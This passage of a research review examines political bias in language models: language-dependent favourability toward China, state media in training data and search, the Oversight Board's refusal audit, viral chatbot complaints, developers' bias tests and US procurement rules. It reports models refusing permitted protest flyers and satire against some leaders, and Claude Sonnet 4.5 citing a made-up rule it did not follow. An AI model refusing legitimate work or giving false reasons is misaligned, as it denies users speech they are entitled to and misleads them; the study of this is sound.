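In the original studies, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and typically lost, so if a model refused to assess Xi in Chinese but criticised him in English, the English answer could count as more favourable. In the new versions, the researchers dropped any question the model refused in either language. This avoids that error but removes many questions for some models. In the cross-national test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek refused the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may understate how much its answers vary with language.

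A small gap between languages can also be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were the more favourable ones only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength based on its wins and losses. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

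P(A wins) = a / (a + b)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. A model with a strength of 40 wins about 98% of comparisons against a competitor with a strength of 1.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases than older ones do, which suggests that memorisation has grown. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The researchers also began counting a match anywhere in the output, which gives longer outputs more chances to match. They rescored the older models' original answers under this rule but did not collect new, longer ones.

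The language gap has therefore kept the same direction across two generations of models. It is harder to tell whether the gap has widened, because the judges and the treatment of refusals changed along with the models. Asking the older models the same questions, with the new judges and the new treatment of refusals, would settle this if the companies still offer those models.

### State media in search results

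State media that isn't in the training data can still influence a chatbot's answer if the chatbot finds it through a web search and uses it. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media the models had received. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments often aim at foreign readers. The language gap in the *Nature* studies comes mainly from text in the local language, but search could bring a government's views into English answers as well.

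Prompt language also affects which outlets chatbots cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined citations of domestic outlets in 16 countries. State-controlled media received 16.7% of these citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English. For questions in the national language, chatbots also cited state-controlled media 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic.

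That ratio reflects how seldom the chatbots cited commercial outlets, and does not mean that they sought out state media. They cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to the outlets' traffic (1.01 times their share), but cited commercial ones far less than expected (0.61 times). Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors could explain the shortfall by preventing chatbots from opening the articles.

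Publishers that block web crawlers are already changing the text available for training. Among the English state media pages in FineWeb, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to independent broadcasters starting to block crawlers. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The figures also depend on how the source database classifies outlets, and in 2025 it moved the American government's Voice of America into the controlled category.

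### Why the name-swapping audit found no such gain

In the name-swapping audit, Elbouanani and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese and Russian did not reduce the models' preference for the West. This does not contradict the *Nature* studies, because a model could rate Sweden above China in both languages and still rate China more favorably in Chinese than in English. However, the audit also found that China's score was slightly lower in Chinese than in English, which does conflict with those studies. The Russian results do not directly conflict with them, because Waight and colleagues did not ask about Russia in Russian. Russia is not among their 37 countries, presumably because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

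The studies differ most in their tasks. To say whether China's legislature is a rubber stamp, a model must draw on what it learned in training, including any official text. Labelling a sentence about a failed funding promise takes only one word, and the evidence is in the sentence itself, so official articles that praise the legislature may have little influence on the label. The format of the answer could matter too. When Chang and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to rate Xi on a five-point scale, the rating was slightly lower in Chinese, whereas GPT-4o's written answers about China were usually more favourable in Chinese. However, the models' numerical verdicts also became more favourable in the Mandarin FavScore test, so the shift is not limited to written answers.

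The *Nature* studies and the audit also differ in the entities they test. Many questions in the *Nature* studies are about leaders and political institutions, and official wording is most common on pages about these subjects. The audit's result for China is for the country's name, which also appears in texts about trade, travel and sport. A model could associate the Communist Party with praise in Chinese without doing the same for "China".

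Differences between the models are a weaker explanation. The audit used downloadable models and the *Nature* studies mostly used commercial ones, but nine of the audit's 16 models were Chinese. If Chinese training text were enough to raise China's score in every task, it should have done so in those nine. Official text also affected a small downloadable model in the Llama experiment, at least in its answers to questions.

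Finally, Waight and colleagues compare an answer about China in Chinese with one in English, whereas Elbouanani and colleagues compare China with all other countries in the same language. Suppose the average country has a raw credibility score of 1.50 in English and 1.60 in Chinese, while China has 1.51 and 1.58. China's score rises by 0.07 but goes from above average to below it. This difference in method could explain the conflict only if Chinese prompts make the labels for most countries more favourable. The written answers showed no such general rise, as the Chinese-prompted version won about half the comparisons on subjects other than China.

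To decide between these explanations, researchers could give the same models both tasks, in both languages, with the same names. They would ask open questions about Xi, the Communist Party, China and similar entities elsewhere, then put those names into the audit's sentences. Native speakers should write the Chinese versions, so that translation does not affect the result. Each explanation predicts something different:

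| Explanation | What a switch from English to Chinese should do |
|---|---|
| Task | Make written answers about China more favourable, but leave the labels unchanged |
| Entities | Improve the labels for Xi and the Communist Party, but not for "China" |
| Models | Make commercial models more favourable to China in both tasks, but downloadable ones in neither |
| Measure | Raise China's raw label score, but not its score relative to other countries |

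More than one of these could be true. The test would also not show whether state media caused the changes, because the models' training data would still be unknown. Running the name-swapping test on the Llama copies from the third study could help show this. If the copy trained on scripted news wrote more favourably about China than the other copies but labelled sentences about it no differently, the scripted news would have changed the model's writing about China without changing its assessment of the evidence in a sentence.

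## Refusals to criticise governments and leaders

Refusals are hard to handle in audits that score answers. FavScore leaves missing answers out of its averages, and the newer comparisons between languages drop any question that a model refused. The Oversight Board made refusals the main result of its July 2026 report. If a model writes a protest flyer against Donald Trump but refuses to write one against Xi Jinping, it has treated them unequally, regardless of which leader it would rate more highly.

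### Ten places and seven requests

The Board chose five places with restrictive speech laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five with permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Restrictive places had to have laws that punish criticism of the authorities, such as lèse-majesté laws against insulting a monarch, and evidence that officials actively enforce them. The Board's enforcement condition matters because defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, many of which rarely use such laws. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, classes the restrictive places as "not free" and the permissive ones as "free".

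In each place, the requests concerned a named person, a high office such as "the King", a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. For each target, the Board asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and the three yes-or-no opinions described earlier. It also asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified, and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. It sent each request five times to each of ten models in March 2026. Of these 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

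Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI each supplied two of the models, and Meta and xAI supplied one each. The models labelled "Claude Sonnet 4" and "Claude Opus 4" in the report are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian address, through cloud services. It switched off the services' optional content filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. Both choices should reduce refusals, so a consumer chatbot built on the same model might refuse more.

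People classified 1,090 responses, which the Board used to build a separate automatic classifier of refusals for each of the seven requests. It then tested the classifiers on 390 other responses, which two reviewers each labelled without seeing the classifier's decision. The reviewers' agreement was 0.964 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The classifiers made ten mistakes, five in each direction, which is far too few to account for the differences the Board reports.

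### Which models refused, and whom they protected

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and ordinary limericks about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China. Nearly all the models that refused any requests refused flyers more often than limericks.

The odds of refusal are 0.52 (0.34 / 0.66) for restrictive places and 0.16 (0.14 / 0.86) for permissive ones, a ratio of about 3.2. The Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between language models, places and targets, gives an odds ratio of 8.6. This estimate is higher because the simple calculation mixes language models that never refuse with ones that refuse most of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

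The legal setting made no significant difference to the other requests. Models refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones, rates so high that they could not differ much. Grok 4 Fast was an exception. It refused 61% of the violent requests about permissive places and 89% of those about restrictive ones, though it never refused an ordinary flyer or limerick about anyone.

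These averages combine models with very different refusal rates. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places but 30% of those about restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59% respectively. Claude Opus 4.1 often refused such requests for almost every place, including 47.5% of those about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. It accounted for about 40% of refusals in the permissive group.

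The requests for flyers against named leaders show the pattern most plainly. The table gives the number of refusals in five attempts.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 |
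| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not reported | 5 |

With only five attempts, a difference of one or two refusals means little. A difference between zero and five refusals is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since it recurs for several leaders.

Some of the reasons models gave for refusing were false. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan, it cited a ban on targeting world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote flyers against Trump and King Charles. A user who asked only about Erdoğan would have had no reason to doubt the rule.

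### Taiwan and the mislabelled table

Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, although it protects political criticism. The ten models refused an average of 23.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with about 11% for the other four places that protect such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5% respectively. Llama and Grok refused none.

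The report's table of Taiwan results seems to attach several of its figures to the wrong models. Because each place had the same number of requests, a model's rate for all five permissive places should be

(4 × rate for the other four + rate for Taiwan) / 5

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives (4 × 7.5 + 47.5) / 5 = 15.5%, which matches the 16% in the report's text. For GPT-5.2, the table implies 31%, but the text gives 23%, which is what the table implies for GPT-5 mini. The Gemini and DeepSeek figures are swapped in a similar way. The figures are probably in alphabetical order by model, with the names beside them in a different order. Averages over all ten models are unaffected, and the Claude, Grok and Llama figures are consistent, so these are the safest to use.

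Taiwan's result weakens both the idea that models simply reproduce speech laws and the defence that refusals protect people from punishment, since a flyer against Taiwan's president puts nobody at legal risk there. The models may instead be avoiding subjects that are sensitive in China, or avoiding disputed territories in general. The Board tested no other disputed territory, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

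### Five places on each side

The 13,524 responses cover only ten places, and repeating the requests does not add more, but the ranking of the places is unlikely to be an accident. CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* lists China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the places with the highest refusal rates. Taiwan, which the Board classes as permissive, came next, followed by Turkey, which it classes as restrictive, and then the other permissive places. There are 252 ways to class five of the ten places as restrictive and five as permissive, and only one would separate high rates from low ones more sharply than the Board's division does. If the classification had nothing to do with refusals, a separation at least this sharp in the expected direction would occur in 2 of the 252 cases, or 0.8%.

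The gap does not depend on a single place either. The permissive rate falls to about 11% without Taiwan, and the restrictive rate falls to about 31% without China.

The choice of places is a bigger problem than their number. The Board picked restrictive places already prominent in debates about content moderation, so the gap could be smaller for less notorious governments. All five are also "not free" in general. Models might respond to an authoritarian government, to frequent news of arrests, or to the speech law itself, and the comparison cannot separate these. Adding democracies that enforce insult laws and authoritarian states that seldom do would help separate them. More wordings would also help, because the main result depends on one request for a flyer and one for a limerick.

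### Reluctance to criticise is different from approval

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but the opinions it gave of the Chinese authorities were negative overall. Only one of its 31 usable answers to the opinion questions about China (3%) was favourable. The model would therefore look protective of the Chinese government in an audit that counted only refusals, but hostile to it in an audit of opinions.

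The same separation appears across the ten models. When they answered, their odds of saying that users should support the government were about an eighth as high for restrictive governments as for permissive ones (odds ratio 0.12, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.82). But their odds of saying that there were no good reasons to protest were 5.5 times as high for restrictive governments (confidence interval 1.3 to 22.7). Both intervals are again wide. The models' answers on whether a leader or institution had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups.

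Llama showed both of the contradictory results by itself. It never advised supporting a restrictive government, nearly always citing human rights, yet it told users that there were no good reasons to join protests against Xi and Erdoğan. Averaging across models therefore does not fully explain the contradiction, although the main contributors to the two results differed. Llama and Grok contributed most to the gap on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models to the gap on protest.

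Safety concerns explain part of this. The models advised against protesting in 232 answers about restrictive places, and the reasoning for 57% of them mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. But the question was whether there were good reasons to join, and there can be good reasons to join a dangerous protest. A more careful answer would have given the reasons and the risks separately.

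DeepSeek's models are different because they are reluctant to criticise China's government and also express favourable opinions of it. DeepSeek V3.2 gave favourable answers to all 60 opinion questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, and DeepSeek R1 did so for 84% of the 56 it answered. R1 was favourable to Turkish leaders and institutions only 2% of the time, so it did not simply favour whoever was in power.

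Grok, by contrast, wrote every flyer and limerick, and its opinions were unfavourable nearly everywhere. Only 2% of its answers were favourable for China, and the same was true for Chile. Taiwan, at 49%, was a rare exception. The Board suggests that such a model may give unfavourable answers about any leader by default, in which case the low figures are not evidence of particular hostility to China or Chile.

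The headline of Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) is therefore a misleading summary of the report. The models were more willing to write criticism of Western leaders when a user asked for it, but they did not volunteer more of it or judge those leaders more harshly. On the question of support, their own opinions tended to favour permissive governments. In the name-swapping audit, too, authoritarian states such as North Korea received some of the lowest scores. "Western" is also a poor label for a group of five places that includes Chile, Japan and Taiwan.

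### Changing only the place

The Board's prompts had the same wording for every place, but the leaders and institutions in them differed in fame and record. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a tighter comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of two cities and the word for the government. One version might be set in Beijing and Shanghai, another in Washington and Atlanta, and a third in the invented cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven. They tested ten models, including several newer than the Board's, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

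Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. The requests were otherwise identical, so their content does not explain the difference. The presence of a place name does not explain it either, because these models' refusal rates for foreign and fictional settings were statistically equivalent.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request involved organising other people, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organising made more difference. Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse help with mobilising people even when the cause was pro-government. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which often tolerates criticism but removes posts that could mobilise people. This may also explain why the Board's models refused flyers more than limericks, since a flyer is used to organise a protest.

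Comparisons between developers' countries were much less reliable. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But if the labels "Chinese" and "American" were shuffled among the eight models, a difference at least that large would arise 24% of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points. The choice of models can therefore determine whether one country's models appear to refuse political requests disproportionately often.

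By contrast, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that the country in question had no effect on the distribution of refusals. Its prompts came from existing controversial or censored content, so the different task may explain the different result. The Board itself found that the legal setting made no significant difference to how often models refused to give opinions or produce violent material. It found the gap in refusals only when it asked for flyers and poems.

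Refusal rates can also miss answers that leave out or play down important facts. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguished such answers from outright refusals and stock denials when they asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. Models usually did one or the other, rarely both. A model with few refusals could therefore still write a flyer that omits the most damaging facts about a leader, and the Board would count it as compliance as long as it contained some criticism. Both kinds of avoidance were mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's own country, which fits DeepSeek's treatment of China but not Claude's refusals to criticise the Thai king.

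### Causes the Board could not separate

The Board names three possible causes, which may work together. A model could have learned that criticising certain leaders is dangerous or improper from news of arrests in its training text, or from the state media discussed above. Later safety training could have taught it a general caution that it applies more readily to some countries. Or a company could have deliberately restricted the output because of government pressure or its own legal worries.

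Any of these causes could produce the same refusal to write a flyer against the King of Thailand. The Board saw only the models' outputs, and the reasons given in them don't establish the cause, as the invented rule about world leaders shows. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write such a flyer on the grounds that it might violate lèse-majesté laws, it could have been following a company policy or repeating material about Thailand from its training data. All six companies tell their users not to break local laws, which could also explain the caution, but the Board has no evidence that these terms caused the refusals.

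The Board tentatively attributes some of the differences to weak associations from training text, and the more consistent behaviour to later training. Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who led the research with two of its staff, thinks many of the effects can be explained without deliberate censorship. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, he suggests that companies may not have checked for them. Paolo Carozza, the Board's co-chair, used stronger language in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026), calling the results "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders".

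The Board emphasises that its requests came from Australia, where the flyers would be legal. But its published prompts don't give the user's location, and the flyer prompt begins by stating that there is a protest in the country concerned. It could reasonably be read as a request for a flyer to hand out there rather than in Australia. Adding a sentence that places both the user and the protest in Brisbane would test this. If refusals fell sharply, concern about local law or safety would probably explain the original refusals. If they did not, the leader's name alone would seem to be enough to trigger a refusal. The limericks are already some evidence against the legal or safety explanation, because that prompt mentions no protest, although satire can also be illegal in some of these places.

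The companies have said little to narrow down the possible explanations. The Associated Press asked several of them about the report and received no immediate replies, according to Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models' output, and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has caused a refusal. These disclosures could reveal deliberate restrictions, but not tendencies that a model acquired without its developer noticing. The Board has no formal power to make the companies change their models.

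## Public complaints, developers' tests and US government rules

The Oversight Board sent each of its requests to each model five times, whereas most public complaints about chatbots and politicians are based on one or two screenshots. Governments have still responded to some of these complaints.

### Complaints about Trump and Modi

In early 2023, a Twitter user asked ChatGPT to "write a poem about the positive attributes of Trump". ChatGPT refused on the grounds that it did not produce content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature", but described Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true", according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023). The tweet got 29 million views, and Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was trying to make the default settings more neutral.

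People at OpenAI told the news site Semafor that no rule or training was designed to make ChatGPT avoid Trump. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* suggests that the model may have learned to avoid him by accident, because the people who graded replies during training would have marked down inflammatory ones, and much online text about Trump is inflammatory. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed in mid-April that ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but not about Trump. By early May it would write both.

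The second complaint came from India in February 2024, when an X user posted Gemini's answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", and cited his party's Hindu nationalism and its crackdown on dissent. The user contrasted this with vaguer answers about other leaders. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* identifies those leaders as Trump and Xi Jinping, but the South China Morning Post names Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

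Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer broke India's rules for internet platforms and several provisions of its criminal code. Google replied that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. Soon afterwards the government told companies to get its explicit permission before offering AI models still in testing to Indian users. The government dropped that requirement on 15 March, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Google also limited which election questions Gemini would answer, including in India. A chatbot that answers fewer questions about every candidate may treat them more equally, but voters learn less from it.

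In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to several chatbots' answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." According to his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last. The release also accuses Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but does not list it among the chatbots that ranked him last. Bailey suggested the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and an explanation of whether they train their models to treat political viewpoints differently.

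In his letter to OpenAI, Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong. He cited Trump's transfer of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*. The chatbots' answers had mentioned other factors, including Trump's use of the slur "shylock" and his association with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, according to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. The prompt has no single correct answer because it does not specify whether policy toward Israel should count for more than a president's language and associations.

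In *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, an article in the newsletter Platformer, two law professors say the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago argues that an official may not threaten a consumer protection case to change how a product ranks the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford adds that such letters can still work because companies may prefer to appease the official. Bailey has since left office.

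### Why one exchange cannot establish a pattern

A chatbot's answers vary at random, so two requests can get different treatment even if the names make no difference. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30% of requests for poems about politicians, whichever politician is named. If a user asks once about Trump and once about Biden, the probability that it refuses only the Trump poem is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. If 1,000 people try this, about 210 will see that result and about 210 will see the reverse. Each group can post screenshots that look like proof of bias. The probability that the chatbot refuses five Trump poems out of five and no Biden poems out of five is about 1 in 2,400, so random variation would be a poor explanation for that result.

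The policy researcher Pranesh Prakash made the same objection to the Modi complaint, pointing out in Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* that a model can answer the question about fascism one way and later give the opposite answer. Repeating the questions would not fully fix the comparison, because Modi, Xi and Zelenskyy have different records.

A test's result can also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Brookings asked ChatGPT whether facts supported the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy, and it answered "Not support". It gave the same answer to the claim that a basic income would be bad policy. Someone who asked only the first question might have concluded that ChatGPT opposed the idea.

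The Missouri complaint has stronger evidence of a repeated result, because chatbots from three companies all ranked Trump last among five presidents. If each had ordered the presidents at random, this would happen only once in 125 times. The agreement suggests a shared tendency, which could come from similar training text. It does not show that the ranking was wrong or that anyone intended it.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

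Two developers published tests of political bias in late 2025. In November, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair take opposing sides but ask for the same kind of reply, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or an evaluation of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are equally helpful. A pair would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The test also records whether replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model being tested refuses.

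Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The small gaps between the top scores mean little because the models ran under different conditions. Anthropic's models had a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) with directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

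Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The graders differed most over Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats such replies.

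The test does name parties in some prompts. The one example pair in Anthropic's announcement concerns Democratic and Republican health policies. This pair changes more than the names, because the two parties' policies differ and good answers about them should differ too. The published score also doesn't show which side got the worse replies. If 94% is the share of pairs that passed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 81 of them, and its score would be the same whether the Republican side got the worse reply in 40 of those or in all 81.

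Anthropic's test focused on American politics and single replies, and the company acknowledges that it did not assess international politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in that test, but in the Oversight Board's test it refused every request for a flyer against Xi and none for a flyer against Trump.

### OpenAI's five-part score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) varies the slant of the user's question. It uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

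GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1, using five criteria. It penalises replies that dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's slant, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side or refuse without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, so a low score is not a count of errors.

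Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had more effect than charged conservative ones. This difference could come from the models or from the prompts, because the five versions ask different things. The charged liberal question about the border accuses the government of racism and mentions dying children, while the charged conservative one proposes using the military.

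OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all replies would equal a tenth of the political ones.

None of the example prompts OpenAI published names a politician or a party, though some mention "conservatives". The test could penalise ChatGPT for volunteering an opinion of Trump, but because it scores one reply at a time, it would not show that ChatGPT had described Biden more warmly in another conversation.

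### Rules for AI that the US government buys

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives examples about race and gender, but none about a model favouring one politician or party over another. In one example, a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images.

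Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the guidance for agencies on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, help for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, including those using paired prompts on political topics, and for details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Where necessary, they can compare performance across languages. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

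Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance "relatively limited", because it bans no particular model and mainly requires information. Individual agencies can go further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in force since 8 May, contains a contract clause under which an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for such bias, with paired prompts "where feasible", and correct it at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. The clause does not apply to the large contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

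The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, has proposed its own clause for AI procurement. The March 2026 draft treated diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an "ideological dogma" that a model may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The agency published a revised proposal on 17 June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

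The case for these rules is that the government is a customer and may refuse to buy a product that sacrifices accuracy to an agenda. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI sold to everyone else. One objection is that the order's definition is one-sided, since DEI is the only dogma it names. Vought's guidance quotes the principle without that example. The two principles can also conflict. An accurate summary of corruption convictions may disadvantage the party whose members committed most of the crimes, and the Energy Department's clause does not specify which principle then takes priority.

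### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy in July 2026 that would cover AI sold to the public. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) traces it to another executive order, in which Trump asked how federal law might override state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The commission argues that consumers expect AI to pursue accuracy, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning even to a company trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI act. Honest disclosure of the model's aims could be a defence.

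The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments. Their chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", according to the FTC. The statement was still a proposal when the consultation closed on 31 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

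The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (FDD, 2026), agrees with the commission that AI's integrity is a consumer protection issue, because people rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help. The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the proposal withdrawn. It argues that the First Amendment bars the commission from judging which outputs are accurate enough, that the commission cannot override state laws without Congress, and that the vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally.

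ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the draft is wrong about both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The first point is strong, because instruction tuning always rewards some answers over others, so no chatbot has an unsteered version to use as a baseline. The second applies to the Missouri case, where the attorney general and the chatbots used different measures of a president's record on antisemitism.

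### Would these tests and rules detect a name-swap difference?

Anthropic's test would probably miss the political gap in the largest name-swapping audit. That gap, between politicians of the left and centre and those of the right, was 0.092 standard deviations per sentence. Suppose a tester compares one randomly chosen politician from each side in each sentence. The difference between two such scores has a variance of about 2, so an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

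n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 / 0.092² ≈ 1,850 pairs

That is more than Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, and it assumes finely graded scores. A test whose judge only decides whether two replies are equally good would need even more pairs. The gap between Western countries and the Global South was much larger, at 0.33, so about 145 pairs would be enough to detect it. Anthropic's test would still miss this gap because the test concentrates on American politics.

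The Energy Department's purchasing clause refers to test suites that the government defines, so the department could include sentences that differ only in a politician's name. The clause also covers systematic favouritism whether or not the developer intended it, while the executive order bans only judgments that developers encode intentionally. Neither the order nor the clause mentions favouritism toward countries or companies. A department that used a model to assess foreign suppliers could comply with both without learning that the model rated identical reports differently for Sweden and Algeria.

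The FTC's proposal would not cover most of these differences either, because it concerns companies that steer their models toward a hidden goal. A company can't disclose a lean it has never measured. Correcting a lean could even raise a legal question. Training a model to label a sentence about a broken promise "not credible", whichever country it names, makes the model more accurate. But there is no agreed correct rating for Trump or Biden, so if a developer trains a chatbot to rate them equally, a regulator could call the change either a correction or undisclosed steering.

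## Where in training the differences arise

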